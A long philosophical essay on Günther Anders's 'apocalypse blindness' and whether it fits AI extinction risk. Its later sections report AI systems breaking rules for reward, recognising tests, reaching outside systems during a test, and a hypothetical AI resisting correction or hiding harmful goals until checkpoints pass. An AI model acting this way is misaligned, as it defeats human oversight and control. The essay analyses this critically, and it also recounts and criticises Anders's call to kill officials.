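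Eatherly died of throat cancer in 1978 and was buried with military honours in Houston. In HUMAN's Dutch documentary *Kroniek van een mythe*, Ray Bell, who had admired him in the courtroom, recalls that the United Press agency reported the death of the "Hiroshima pilot". Bell says the myth lasted until the day Eatherly died.

### If the repentance was partly invented

Anders's idea of guiltless guilt doesn't depend on the truth about Eatherly, because it describes a person's position rather than his feelings. Someone is guiltlessly guilty if he helps to cause a horror that he did not grasp and would have rejected, whether he lies awake over it for the rest of his life or says, like Stiborik, that it was just a bigger bomb. The idea may also fit people far from any war, possibly including some of the AI researchers who now publicly regret their work.

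Anders took consolation from a different claim, that someone who had been a part in a machine could afterwards keep his conscience awake and try to take in what he had done. He offered Eatherly as the proof. Eatherly very probably suffered, and the mixture of vanity and concern that Dugger described is ordinary enough in a conscience. But the case fails as proof, because Anders needed Eatherly to have tried to grasp the scale of the act by himself. The message to Hiroshima was partly in Anders's wording, Eatherly's explanations of his crimes came after Anders's, and in the letter about the bridge Eatherly described the destruction of the city as a mistake.

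Anders stood by the letters and reprinted them in 1982, eighteen years after Huie's book. But in a 1964 open letter to Eichmann's son Klaus, he had already made his argument without relying on Eatherly. He wrote that anyone who tries and fails to imagine what his work will lead to should take that failure as a warning and refuse to go on. This advice is for people who have not yet acted, and whether it is good does not depend on anyone having repented of Hiroshima.

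A better witness from the same island is George Zabelka, a Catholic priest who was a chaplain on Tinian in 1945 and ministered to the airmen who dropped the bombs. Soon after the war he saw dying children in Nagasaki, but for more than twenty years he still did not think he had done anything wrong. He changed his mind slowly, largely through the example of Martin Luther King and by rereading the Gospels, and in the 1980s he went to Hiroshima and Nagasaki to ask the survivors to forgive him. A chaplain is not quite a screw in a machine, though Zabelka said his silence had helped to keep it running. Seeing the children had not been enough to change him. He also needed time and a moral teaching by which to judge his own conduct.

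## How Anders's warnings were received

The West German movement against nuclear weapons had discovered Anders before his letters to Eatherly made him better known. In March 1958 parliament voted to let the army have nuclear weapons, which would stay under American control. The Social Democrats, then in opposition, led a campaign called Fight Nuclear Death, and according to Pollmann one and a half million people protested over several months. That April Anders wrote to Hannah Arendt that he had become a "so-called nuclear moral expert" from whom people wanted only exclamation marks.

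The campaign failed. Costello notes that polls showed most West Germans rejected nuclear weapons. But voters had given Adenauer an absolute majority in September 1957, five months after the Göttingen physicists' appeal. In July 1958 his party also won North Rhine-Westphalia, the largest state, where the Social Democrats had made the bomb a main issue. The Social Democrats dropped the campaign and in 1959 accepted NATO's policy of deterrence. A smaller movement carried on outside parliament and from 1960 marched every Easter.

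Anders mattered most to the students. Wolfgang Fritz Haug, then a student himself, later counted Anders's Berlin seminar of February 1959 among the founding moments of *Das Argument*, a journal that became important to the West German left. Anders was probably its most published author in its first years. During the same visit to Berlin, he gave a lecture on responsibility at the Free University, where he said that refusing to take part in murder was only a first step because it does not stop the murder.

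Some readers adopted his vocabulary more readily than his reasoning. In 1961 Thomas Metscher, a young Marxist, published a long article in *Das Argument* that largely paraphrased Anders and defined life, in capital letters, as not having been murdered yet. Pollmann points out that Metscher used the word "annihilation" constantly and never mentioned the Jews. Anders mentioned their murder only briefly in his Berlin lecture. The year before the lecture, a court in Ulm had given reduced sentences to men who had murdered more than 5,000 Jews, treating them as accessories because responsibility had been divided. Anders left this case out of the lecture, although it clearly illustrated his argument that the division of labour weakens conscience.

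A friend complained that Anders was spending his life on one "nuclear idée fixe" and missing everything else. Anders more or less agreed, conceding that the question of whether the world would go on at all had no depth and that the apocalypse was banal.

Other intellectuals sympathised but did not march. *Günther Anders und die 68er-Bewegung* (Dries, 2019) retells Anders's story of falling ill before an Easter march and asking the philosopher Theodor Adorno to speak in his place. Adorno said that he did not run behind any flag. Anders told him to run in front of it, and Adorno hung up. In a 1963 letter, Adorno explained that he had not written about the bomb because an intellectual's clenched fist was so out of proportion to such a device. Anders had described this attitude in 1956, when he wrote that people feel unconcerned by what they can do nothing about.

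### Jaspers and the price of survival

In November 1958 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to withdraw their troops from West Berlin. Three months later Anders spoke there to students who, without the protection of American bombs, might soon have lived under Soviet rule. The philosopher Karl Jaspers had just published a book about the choice between keeping such bombs and risking Soviet rule.

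*Nuclear existentialism* (Bousquet, 2024) shows that Jaspers thought humanity would probably destroy itself, and that he wanted people's fear to grow until it changed them, so it is hard to accuse him of apocalypse blindness. He expected treaties to fail unless individuals changed first. He disagreed with Anders about what people may give up to survive.

Jaspers's argument starts from two dangers, the bomb and totalitarian rule. Following Arendt, he held that a totalitarian state not only oppresses people but also destroys their capacity to judge and act for themselves. He thought this freedom gives human life its worth, and that people are most fully human when they are ready to risk their lives for it. Submitting to totalitarian rule to get rid of the bomb would therefore preserve humanity as a biological species but destroy what made it worth preserving. He gave the two dangers equal weight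 and rejected surrender as a way to secure peace.

The argument is stronger because, if only one side disarms, the other still has the bomb and can dictate terms. Anders's rule that one should own only things whose maxims one could adopt does not address what happens to people who follow it when their neighbours do not.

Anders disliked the book, but mostly complained to Arendt about its tone. He wrote that it lacked urgency and sounded as if Jaspers had dictated it. He added that physicists despised it so much that he had almost begun to defend it. In December 1959 he called his own arguments "starkly anti-Jasperian" and supposed that he and Arendt stood on two shores, each out of sight of the other. He never fully explained why, as Grelz points out in *Are We Creating a "World Without Us"?* (2026).

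Anders comes closest to answering Jaspers in the "Theses for the Atomic Age", where he says that the nuclear threat turns the earth into a concentration camp without an exit. Pollmann takes him to mean the extreme loss of liberty in the camps more than the killing. On this reading, Jaspers offered a false choice, because a state that defends freedom by threatening everyone with extinction has already taken their freedom away.

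This reply is weak, because the students in West Berlin, though they lived under the nuclear threat, could still invite Anders, print his essays and attack their own government, which students in East Berlin could not do. Anders had some reason to know the difference, since he had been in West Berlin in June 1953, the month Soviet troops put down a workers' revolt in the East. His notes, however, hardly acknowledge the tension in the city.

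Hans Morgenthau, an American scholar of international politics who admired Jaspers's book, made a better argument in 1961. He argued that people who die for freedom count on others surviving to benefit from their sacrifice and remember them. A war that leaves nobody alive makes their sacrifice pointless. Anders could have made the same point with his image of the sinking ship.

Oppression can also end, as it did when the peoples of Eastern Europe got rid of their communist governments in 1989, but nobody recovers from extinction. Jaspers could answer that a future total state might last much longer than the Soviet one, and that keeping the bomb brings only a risk of extinction. Suppose, with invented figures, that keeping it adds 5 percentage points to the chance of extinction and takes 30 off the chance of total rule. A country should then keep the bomb unless extinction is more than six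 times as bad as total rule. Jaspers and Anders disagreed about how to weigh the two outcomes, and neither tried to estimate the chances.

### Responsibility for the whole world

Older ethics dealt mainly with what people owe to those near them. Andrén (2019), in *Karl Jaspers on the Atomic Bomb and Responsibility*, credits Jaspers with extending responsibility to humanity as a whole, about twenty years before philosophers such as Hans Jonas extended it to nature and future generations. Grelz replies that Anders preceded both Jaspers and Jonas with his 1956 book.

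She has good evidence in Jonas's case. He and Anders met as students in Husserl's seminar in the 1920s and stayed friends for life. Before Jonas published a volume of essays in 1974, he wrote to Anders to apologise for having come too close to his arguments. In those essays he recommended a healthy fear of our own "Promethean" power. Five years later, in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, he argued that people must act so that genuine human life can continue, and he again gave fear an important part, this time in discovering what is at stake. Anders answered the apology by saying he was proud of Jonas, as a son is proud of his father. The letters show that Jonas knew about the overlap and thought he owed Anders something, but they don't show how much of his work he would have written without him.

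Her evidence that Anders influenced Jaspers is much weaker, as she says herself. Anders and Arendt stayed with Jaspers in Heidelberg in the late 1920s, long before the atomic bomb existed. In April 1958 Anders asked Arendt to draw Jaspers's attention to a newspaper article he had written, but there is no evidence that she did, or that Jaspers ever read Anders's 1956 book. Jaspers gave his radio talk on the bomb also in 1956. He had been writing about an impending ruin of humanity since about 1930, and Bousquet cites a 1950 lecture in which he discussed conscience and the atomic bomb. Grelz thinks it unlikely that Anders influenced him, and these dates make even her claim that Anders came first doubtful in Jaspers's case.

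She also finds that Jaspers trusted reason to teach people responsibility, whereas Anders and Jonas relied on imagination. Relying on imagination did not keep Jonas from success. The German book trade gave its Peace Prize to Jaspers in 1958 and to Jonas in 1987, but never to Anders.

### Protest and violence in the 1980s

At the end of 1979 NATO decided to station new American missiles in Western Europe, and mass protest returned. Anders was almost eighty. The 1982 collection *Hiroshima ist überall* reprinted the Japanese diary and the Eatherly letters for a generation that had been too young to read them when they first appeared. The next year the city of Frankfurt awarded him its Adorno Prize, though he and Adorno had been on difficult terms.

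In October 1983 around a million West Germans demonstrated against the missiles, and polls suggested that most other West Germans agreed with them. Yet voters had re-elected a government that supported the missiles in March, and parliament approved them in November.

Anders had doubted protest from the start. In 1958 he told Arendt that protesting was today's form of praying and amounted to renouncing action. When two young activists wrote to him in 1983 about a candlelit march, he replied that they were turning rebellion into a procession and helping their opponents. In 1986, some time after the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April, he said in an interview with the magazine *natur* that nonviolence could no longer achieve anything.

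Anders argued from the law of self-defence. He said that the nuclear powers and the nuclear industry threaten everyone's lives, including those of people who never agreed to it, and that this puts humanity in a state of emergency in which people may defend themselves by force. Since marches and fasts had not removed the threat, he thought only force remained. At first he had meant blocking the roads to nuclear sites, then sabotaging the sites, and finally he defended killing the people responsible. He compared those who resisted to the French Resistance and said that the aim was still a world without violence.

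West Germans had reason to take such words literally. The Red Army Faction, a left-wing terrorist group, had been murdering officials and businessmen since the 1970s. In July 1986 it killed Karl Heinz Beckurts, a nuclear physicist on the board of Siemens, and his driver.

Replies to Anders filled much of a book in 1987. Among the fiercest critics was Horst Mahler, a lawyer who had helped to found the Red Army Faction and had since renounced it. He told Anders in an open letter that in 1970 he would have taken him for a prophet, called him a desk murderer and compared him to Hitler and Himmler. (Mahler later became a neo-Nazi himself, an irony that Dries does not miss.)

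Eckhard Wittulski, a scholar of Anders whom Costello cites, called the reactions "Pavlovian". He thought both sides seized on the word "violence" and hardly asked whether there was an emergency. Some later readers treat the call as a thought experiment, meant to make people see the threat they live under. Dries has given this view some support, but he also says that Anders worded the call unmistakably. Anders did not claim to have been misunderstood, and shortly before his death in 1992 he said he took nothing back.

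Anders's critics had the better case. Force in self-defence has to be capable of stopping the attack, and murdering a minister or plant manager would not stop it, because a successor would take over within days. Anders himself had argued for thirty years that individuals hardly matter in the apparatus they serve. He had also said that even President Truman did not grasp what he was doing, yet to justify killing ministers and managers he had to treat them as murderers who knew what they were doing.

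Peaceful means had achieved something. In 1978, after a campaign in which Anders took part, Austrians voted by a majority of about one percentage point not to start up the finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf. After Chernobyl, he wrote scornfully of Viennese shoppers who kept buying lettuce because they could not see any radioactivity on it. Costello contrasts this with later research, which found that many Europeans did take precautions with food and that the accident turned public opinion against nuclear power for years. Anders was by then old and infirm and gave speeches by recording, so he may have judged the public by what he heard in the shops.

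### Why English readers came to him late

Fuchs blames the lack of translations, which surely explains a large part of it. In September 2014 a web page at UC Santa Barbara announced that Anders's long essay on radio and television was finally available in full in English. The English version was made from a Spanish translation. Anders also made work difficult for the translators of his shorter texts. Costello describes a constant tension between his literary standards and the needs of an international movement.

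Philosophers usually become known in another language through universities, where colleagues teach their work and former students edit and translate it. Anders had no such students. Dries reports that he had chances of a professorship in both East and West Germany after the war and took neither, though Adorno, in their exchange of 1963, doubted that Anders would have turned one down. Anders compared academics who write for academics to a baker who bakes rolls only for other bakers. He told Adorno that one must sometimes compose for the mouth organ, because it is the only instrument people have.

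Anders's deliberate exaggeration hurt his reception among the readers he was not writing for. It works in a speech, where the audience recognizes it as exaggeration. But a philosopher who reads the same sentence in a book will ask whether it is true, and often it is not. Exaggeration also makes it hard to judge afterwards how far a warning was right.

Interest in Anders began to revive in the mid-2000s, according to Costello, and grew after the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011. In 2016 the political scientists Rens van Munster and Casper Sylvest made him one of four main figures in their book *Nuclear Realism*. Bousquet returned to him after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 revived fears of nuclear war. The Brooklyn Rail's *Welcome to the Anderscene* (2024) rereads him in light of climate change, and Compact's *Gunther Anders the Philosopher at the End of the World* connects him with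 the technology industry's talk of the end times. People have rediscovered Anders whenever they had something new to fear, so the renewed interest in him is better evidence of their fears than of whether he was right.

### Features to look for in another case

Readers can compare the reception of another warning with that of Anders's warnings by looking for five things, but the evidence for them is uneven.

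The evidence is strongest for sympathy without action. West Germans told pollsters that they opposed nuclear weapons and then elected governments that wanted them, in the late 1950s and again in 1983. The same comparison can be made wherever there are both polls and votes, but people choose a government for many reasons, so an election is an imprecise measure of their views on one issue. In Austria's 1978 referendum on the Zwentendorf nuclear power plant, which asked about nothing else, a majority voted against the plant.

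The charge of stirring up emotion instead of making arguments is also well documented, though more against the antinuclear movement than against Anders. The historian Lawrence Wittner found that officials often gave way to protesters they publicly dismissed as irrational and emotional. Eugene Rabinowitch, who edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, made a similar criticism from within the movement in 1951, when he reproached his colleagues for trying to "frighten men into rationality". The charge was partly fair to Anders, since he did want to frighten people. It is an evasion only when critics use it to avoid his argument, which Jaspers, for one, did not do.

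The evidence that critics focused on the messenger instead of the claim comes from two episodes. Bryden and Huie examined Eatherly's character at length, but Anders had invited this by presenting Eatherly as proof of the claim. Mahler's letter was mostly abuse, but he was replying to Anders's call to kill people, not to a warning.

The evidence for political labelling is weakest in Anders's own case. In January 1959, a month before he visited Berlin, a student congress against nuclear weapons there called for talks with East Germany. Social Democrats, including the later chancellor Helmut Schmidt, accused communists of steering the congress. The accusation had some basis, because the magazine whose editors had pushed the resolution through was secretly taking East German money. Anders held that the bomb was as bad in Soviet hands as in American ones.

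English-language readers undoubtedly recognized Anders late, but this is largely untrue of German readers. West German students were reading him within three years of his book's publication, and he won a major prize in his lifetime. To judge whether another warning was recognized late, one would have to compare when it first appeared with when experts, officials and the public each began to discuss it seriously, because those dates may be decades apart.

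## Whether AI fits the diagnosis

Most writers who apply Anders to AI use his idea of Promethean shame, the feeling of being inferior to machines, rather than apocalypse blindness. People can feel inferior to a machine that threatens nobody, so even a widespread feeling of inferiority to chatbots is not evidence of blindness to a danger of extinction.

### Who has applied Anders to AI

The writer who comes closest to the question of extinction did so in a Cambridge dissertation. Hecker (2018), in *Existential Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being*, examined existential risk studies, the field that Nick Bostrom started in the early 2000s to study dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Its members thought they were almost alone. Bostrom wrote in 2009 that recent years had seen three serious books and one major paper on the topic. Hecker answered that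 Heidegger, Arendt and Anders had observed the same change in the human condition decades earlier, though they wanted to understand it more than to manage it. (One of the examiners was Casper Sylvest, who had helped to revive interest in Anders with *Nuclear Realism*.)

In the last chapter, Hecker applied to AI Anders's idea that people can do more than they can understand or imagine. Many who fear that AI will end humanity also hope that it will solve all our other problems, and Hecker saw in this some of the unhealthy attitudes to technology that Anders had described. Hecker also complained that the field wants to save humanity by a kind of reasoning that cannot make sense of what humanity is. The history is right and the complaint may be too, but neither bears on whether AI could kill everyone, and people could prevent that without a theory of what humanity is.

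The recent essays are mostly about shame. Political Theology Network's *Technological Totalitarianism* describes people who measure themselves by the speed, scale and precision of their machines and feel they fall short. They let AI systems write their texts, choose among job applicants and act as therapists, and so make themselves obsolete. The essay calls this a "philosophical obsolescence" and distinguishes it from the actual disappearance of humans. It also warns of mass killing, but by totalitarian regimes that treat people as superfluous, not by an AI with goals of its own.

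Political Theology Network's *Günther Anders as Prophet* adds that people have long modelled the mind on their latest device. The ancients compared it to a wax tablet and Freud to a steam engine, and now we measure our own thinking against the language model and find it poor. The essay also discusses autonomous weapons, whose advocates promise that a weapon programmed with the laws of war would never commit a massacre like the one at My Lai, where American soldiers murdered Vietnamese villagers in 1968. The essay casts doubt on whether such a weapon would do what the helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson did when he landed between the soldiers and the villagers.

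The reviewer in Public Discourse treats the two ideas as one and names nuclear weapons as the main cause of Promethean shame in Anders's day. In Anders's book, well-made devices in general cause the shame, and the bomb is the subject of a separate essay. The reviewer worries mainly that AI and transhumanism, the project of taking people beyond their biological limits, will change what it means to be human. The reviewer finds Anders's appeal to feeling too vague to prevent this and thinks only Christian metaphysics can. The worry is serious, but this change could happen without anybody dying.

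The two ideas do overlap in one story Anders told, about General Douglas MacArthur, who had wanted measures in the Korean War that might have started a third world war. In Anders's account, the government took the decision away from MacArthur and gave it to a computer. In fact, President Truman overruled MacArthur and dismissed him in April 1951. Anders took the story to show that people who think a machine judges better than they do will let it decide even whether they survive.

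Some recent accounts of how AI could end human control follow a similar pattern. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, discusses scenarios of "gradual disempowerment", in which AI becomes better than human experts in one field after another, and people give up their part in the economy, culture and government until institutions no longer serve them. Someone ashamed of his own judgment has little reason to overrule the machine, so Promethean shame would speed this up, although none of these writers makes the connection. Jedlička finds the scenarios implausible because society in them slides towards catastrophe without any real opposition, whereas people have usually fought over new technologies and changed their course.

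Of the works that cite Anders, only Spiegel's *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that people fear extinction by AI too much. Spiegel thinks they overestimate the danger of an armed AI that sets its own goals, and underestimate the dangers of lost privacy, faked videos and social scoring. She mentions Anders's book as an example of the fears that accompany disruptive technologies, and thinks people now project a similar fear onto AI. She also points out that science fiction shaped the idea of runaway machine intelligence, and that the idea relies partly on the steady growth of computing power, which is not a law of nature.

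Anders is an odd example, because the bombs he feared existed and could do much of what he said. An idea's origin in fiction doesn't count against it either. H. G. Wells wrote about "atomic bombs" in a 1914 novel. The physicist Leo Szilard read it in 1932, and the next year he thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

### A danger known by inference

None of these writers compares the bomb and AI point by point, so most conclusions drawn from such a comparison are not theirs.

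By 1956 anyone could know what an atomic bomb does to a city. Nobody had seen hydrogen bombs end mankind, so Anders also relied on an inference, but a short one. He reasoned from one destroyed city to many, and from the fallout of one test to the fallout of hundreds, and physicists could measure much of what this inference depended on. The inference to extinction by AI has four steps, and nobody has observed the last, a permanent loss of control, even on the scale of one city.

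There is evidence for parts of the earlier steps. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that some AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of a reward, and that the most advanced can often tell when someone is testing them. They also cite a 2023 review of the evidence by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) hold that we can only judge how plausible such futures are, not prove or disprove them.

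Anders said that people knew about the bomb but did not comprehend it. His diagnosis therefore requires that there be something to know, and the most important difference here is that the case for extinction by AI rests on a disputed argument and some early evidence. Someone who stays calm about AI may be waiting for more evidence, whereas a reader in 1956 had little reason to wait for proof that hydrogen bombs worked.

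The two cases also differ in what people fail to picture. People could picture the cause of a nuclear catastrophe, an explosion, but not its extent. An AI catastrophe would also kill everyone, but few people can picture its cause. Those who warn of it have therefore turned to fables. Hecker mentions King Midas, whose touch turned even his daughter to gold, and an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which turns all of humanity into them. The physicist Stephen Hawking, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, spoke of an engineer who has nothing against ants but floods an anthill for a hydroelectric project.

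Fables such as the paperclip maximizer explain well how a system could do enormous harm without malice, but they do little to help people feel that harm. A man who laughs at the paperclip story finds it silly, rightly or wrongly, rather than too horrible to take in. The "supraliminal", Anders's word for effects too large to feel, can apply to his reaction only once he accepts that such harm could happen.

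### An instrument that may act

Anders judged an instrument by whether people could adopt as their own rule what it does whenever it works as designed. For most of today's AI the result is as unclear as it is for a kitchen knife, because the same model can translate a poem or help a swindler. The essay on totalitarianism from Political Theology Network identifies speed, scale and efficiency as AI's maxims. But these suit a post office and not a deathbed, so they don't settle whether anyone should own such a system.

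The argument that AI could cause human extinction supplies a much more definite maxim. Hecker sets out two claims it rests on. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that a system of any intelligence can have practically any final goal, so a very intelligent system need not be kind. The second, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that almost any goal gives a capable system reason to gather resources, resist correction and protect the goal itself.

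Yudkowsky explained this with a story in which someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses it because he does not want to kill and foresees that he would if he took it. A system with a harmful goal would refuse correction for the same reason.

If the second thesis is true, such a system will follow the rule "gather resources and resist correction", whatever its owner intends, unless its designers manage to prevent it. Hardly anyone could want that as a general law. It is the sort of maxim Anders was looking for, and it fits AI more literally than it fitted the bomb, since a bomb pursues no goals. The danger doesn't require a conscious system, only an agent in the computer scientists' sense. Spiegel notes that they use the word for anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, while philosophers expect an agent to have weighed and chosen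 its own aims.

But Anders assumed that people can discover an instrument's maxim by examining it, and with AI they mostly cannot. Rendall and colleagues point out that many different goals can lead to the same behaviour in training. A bomb's designer, by contrast, can estimate the size of the explosion before anyone builds the bomb. To cover AI, Anders's rule would have to say that nobody should own a powerful thing whose maxim they cannot discover. Anders never wrote this, and the rule would need the word "powerful" to avoid forbidding ownership of harmless things whose maxims nobody knows, such as cats.

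In his open letter to Klaus Eichmann, Anders described a world that is turning into a single machine, in which people serve as parts, raw material or waste. Like the paperclip maker in the fable, this machine hates no one and never has enough. But it consists of offices, firms and states, and people could in principle stop working for it.

Anders also told people to refuse to see the bomb as a means to an end. That advice does not carry over to AI. Few people hoped for anything from the bomb except deterrence, but even Rendall and colleagues, who warn of extinction, think advanced AI might largely end scarcity as a cause of conflict. A person who accepts a small risk of disaster for a cure for cancer has seen both the danger and the benefit, though he may be making a terrible mistake.

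### Copies and tests

Anders thought that nobody could get rid of the bomb because the blueprints would survive, but he underrated how much else a bomb requires. His argument fits AI better, because anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers set by training, has the finished model and not just instructions for making one. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of a model called LLaMA to approved researchers. Within about a week someone had put them on the internet for anybody to copy, and there is no way to recall those copies.

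Copying does not yet make AI models dangerous, because a model too weak to threaten humanity stays too weak however often people copy it. The largest models also need many expensive chips to run, and governments can still control those chips. Rendall and colleagues doubt that this will last, because they expect better methods to make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware in the long run. They also note that AI is much harder to count than missiles.

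Anders refused to call the explosions in the Pacific experiments, because their effects left the laboratory. In 2026, AI agents under test reached real computer systems outside the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, describes one such case. The resemblance is only partial, because nobody could have contained the fallout from a hydrogen bomb exploded in the open air, whereas the people who ran the AI test meant to contain the agents and failed. With better containment, the test would have been an experiment even by Anders's definition. His objection applies better to public releases, since developers discover much of what a system does only after millions of people have begun to use it.

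### Builders who warn

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei have all continued to build AI after warning that it could end in disaster. In 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, Altman said that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime. In 2025, Musk, another OpenAI co-founder who now has a rival company, put the chance of annihilation at 20 per cent. The same year, Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the chance that things would go "really, really badly" at 25 per cent, though that is vaguer than extinction.

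Amodei returned to the subject in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), where he wrote that AI self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (ANI, September 2026) reported that he wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, companies to coordinate the pace of progress, and countries to cooperate. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, but did not commit to slowing down alone.

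The people building AI are hard to fit into Anders's account. He told Eatherly that people could not approve of catastrophic actions if they could imagine the effects. Yet AI's builders publicly describe the possible effects of their work, give percentages for the risk of extinction, and keep building.

Perhaps the people who warn of extinction by AI do not believe what they say. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reports the AI researcher Timnit Gebru's view that talk of extinction is a diversion by people who have invested heavily in AI companies. Bareis and colleagues add that a company is sure to get attention if it warns that its own product could get out of control. Such motives surely exist, and Anders gave them too little attention in the case of the bomb. But they don't explain all the warnings. Altman gave his before OpenAI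 had anything to sell, and many academics with no stake in the companies have given warnings too.

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, argues that people who really expected extinction would want to stop all AI research. Most AI researchers stay in the field, so the paper infers that at some level they must think extinction is a distant prospect. An admirer of Anders could conclude from the same conduct that they know about the danger without feeling it. It is easy to say that the chance of extinction is a quarter, and Anders would have called that knowledge without comprehension. But the fact that researchers keep working doesn't show whether they lack the belief or the feeling.

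Both explanations also leave out the builders' stated reason, that others would build AI anyway and less safely. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would therefore be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. In an early statement that Hecker quotes, OpenAI said that when AI comes close to human level, there should be a leading institution that can put a good outcome for all above its own interest.

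Some invented figures show what this reason can justify. Suppose the risk of disaster is 20 per cent if only careless companies build advanced AI, and 15 per cent if a careful company is among the leaders. The head of the careful company should then build, even if he has all the moral imagination Anders asks for, because staying out would add 5 percentage points to the risk. But if his company also makes the others hurry, and this adds 8 points, the risk rises to 23 per cent and he should stay out. The decision depends on whether the safety gained from another careful competitor outweighs the danger of speeding up the work, and he cannot settle that by imagining the disaster more fully.

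Rendall and colleagues think that competition, at least between countries, mostly speeds up work on AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the United States should race to stay ahead of China because a country with a comfortable lead could use some of it to make AI safe. Rendall and colleagues object that a race leaves less time for safety research, takes money and people away from that research, and makes cooperation between the rivals harder. The leader also might not use its lead for safety. If several competitors disagree about what is safe, the least cautious may decide for everyone.

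Aschenbrenner also feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent. Karl Jaspers had posed a similar choice between two evils, totalitarianism and the bomb. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative is to fall behind a rival. People who reason this way need not be blind to the apocalypse, since Jaspers was not.

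Anders's simplest claim is that whoever grasps the danger will stop. So the builders refute it only if they do grasp the danger, and their words cannot prove that. Their actions once their reason for building no longer applies would be better evidence. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project because he feared that Germany would build the bomb first. When he learned near the end of 1944 that the Germans had given up the attempt, he left. Nearly all his colleagues stayed, so by then they must have had some reason other than the German bomb. If Amodei and his rivals ever reach a deal to slow down that each of them can check, those who keep to it will have shown that they meant what they said. Admitting evaluators is weaker evidence because it requires a company to give up much less.

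Anders described people as guiltlessly guilty if they had not understood the effect of their work at the time. The builders of AI do not fit this description, because someone who publishes his estimate of the risk cannot later claim that he did not understand it. Geoffrey Hinton comes closer. He worked on neural networks for decades, when machines cleverer than people seemed very far off, and left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger. He told the *New York Times* that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have". Eatherly could have made this excuse with more justification, since other weather pilots were in the air that morning.

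### The case against expecting extinction

Richards and colleagues, who work on AI at universities in Montreal and at Google, grant that extinction by a superintelligent AI is possible, but they doubt it because of how species have died out in the past. One species can end another by competing with it for resources, hunting it, or changing its environment, and superior intelligence does not decide whether this happens. In the Late Devonian, the spread of plants probably helped cause the loss of three-quarters of all species, many of them more intelligent than plants.

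They argue that AI cannot mine metals, make chips or keep power stations running, so killing us would cut off its own supplies. A superintelligence would understand this and have the same reason to preserve people as people have to preserve the plants that produce their oxygen. Its interests would change only after someone had automated everything from the mine to the data centre. That would take a long time, because robots improve much more slowly than software, and people would have a chance to intervene at every major step.

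They also compare the appeal to extinction with Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that it is rational to believe in God, however unlikely his existence, because the loss from wrongly disbelieving would be infinite. An infinite loss outweighs every other consideration, which leaves nothing to debate. In practice, nobody reasons this way. A large asteroid could also end humanity, but societies spend little on stopping one because other dangers are far more likely.

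Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found almost none that considered the chips, energy, money and political conditions on which AI depends. Many of the papers defined "artificial general intelligence" poorly, and some assumed that machines would become conscious. One paper suggested that language-based systems could bring the risk down to about 0.05 per cent, while another argued that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Bareis and colleagues think such figures give an unjustified impression of objectivity.

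In one of the more sceptical of these papers, the philosopher David Thorstad argued that an AI which improves itself will not grow in intelligence without limit, because hardware is already improving more slowly and research takes more and more effort for the same result. He considered unlimited growth an extraordinary claim and asked for extraordinary evidence. Bareis and colleagues collected the papers for their review in September 2024, so it does not cover what AI systems have learned to do since.

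Those who warn of extinction by AI make their strongest reply to the argument about checkpoints. Companies want to automate mines and factories to save money, and may well end AI's dependence on people without any AI causing this. Until then, a system with harmful goals would have good reason to behave well, so people could pass one checkpoint after another and see nothing wrong. Rendall and colleagues add that a superintelligence could spread copies of itself through the internet or persuade people to act for it, though nobody knows how far persuasion could go. A checkpoint also helps only if people are willing to stop there, and fear of falling behind a rival makes them less willing.

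The comparison with Pascal is weaker. His wager requires an infinite loss because the probability may be tiny. Even a 1 per cent chance of extinction would mean an expected loss of 80 million of the 8 billion people now alive, which is finite but enough to justify a large effort. A sceptic can still deny that the chance is that high, and there are no past cases from which to estimate it.

The sceptics also say that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI is doing now. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that such talk had caused the boom in AI investment, which the success of ChatGPT explains more simply. They add that more investment need not distract from present harms, because it could also pay for work on them.

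On balance, Richards and colleagues give good reasons to think that an AI which still depends on human labour will not suddenly wipe us out, but they do not show that people will use the time this gives them well. Anders's diagnosis does not describe these writers, because they have gone through the argument, identified the steps they reject, and named developments that would worry them more, such as a fully automated economy.

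### What a failure of imagination proves

The political scientist James Fearon has asked how anyone can constructively define a superintelligence if, by hypothesis, we cannot now conceive of it. Rendall and colleagues think he is discounting the threat for this reason, and they reply that something can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, but biological warfare has become a real risk.

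They are right about that, but it does not fully answer Fearon's question. Being unable to picture a result is different from being unable to explain how it would happen. Nobody can picture 8 billion deaths, but that has no bearing on how likely they are. But if nobody can describe a workable way for AI to cause them, that is some reason for doubt, just as the lack of a workable design is a reason to doubt a perpetual motion machine.

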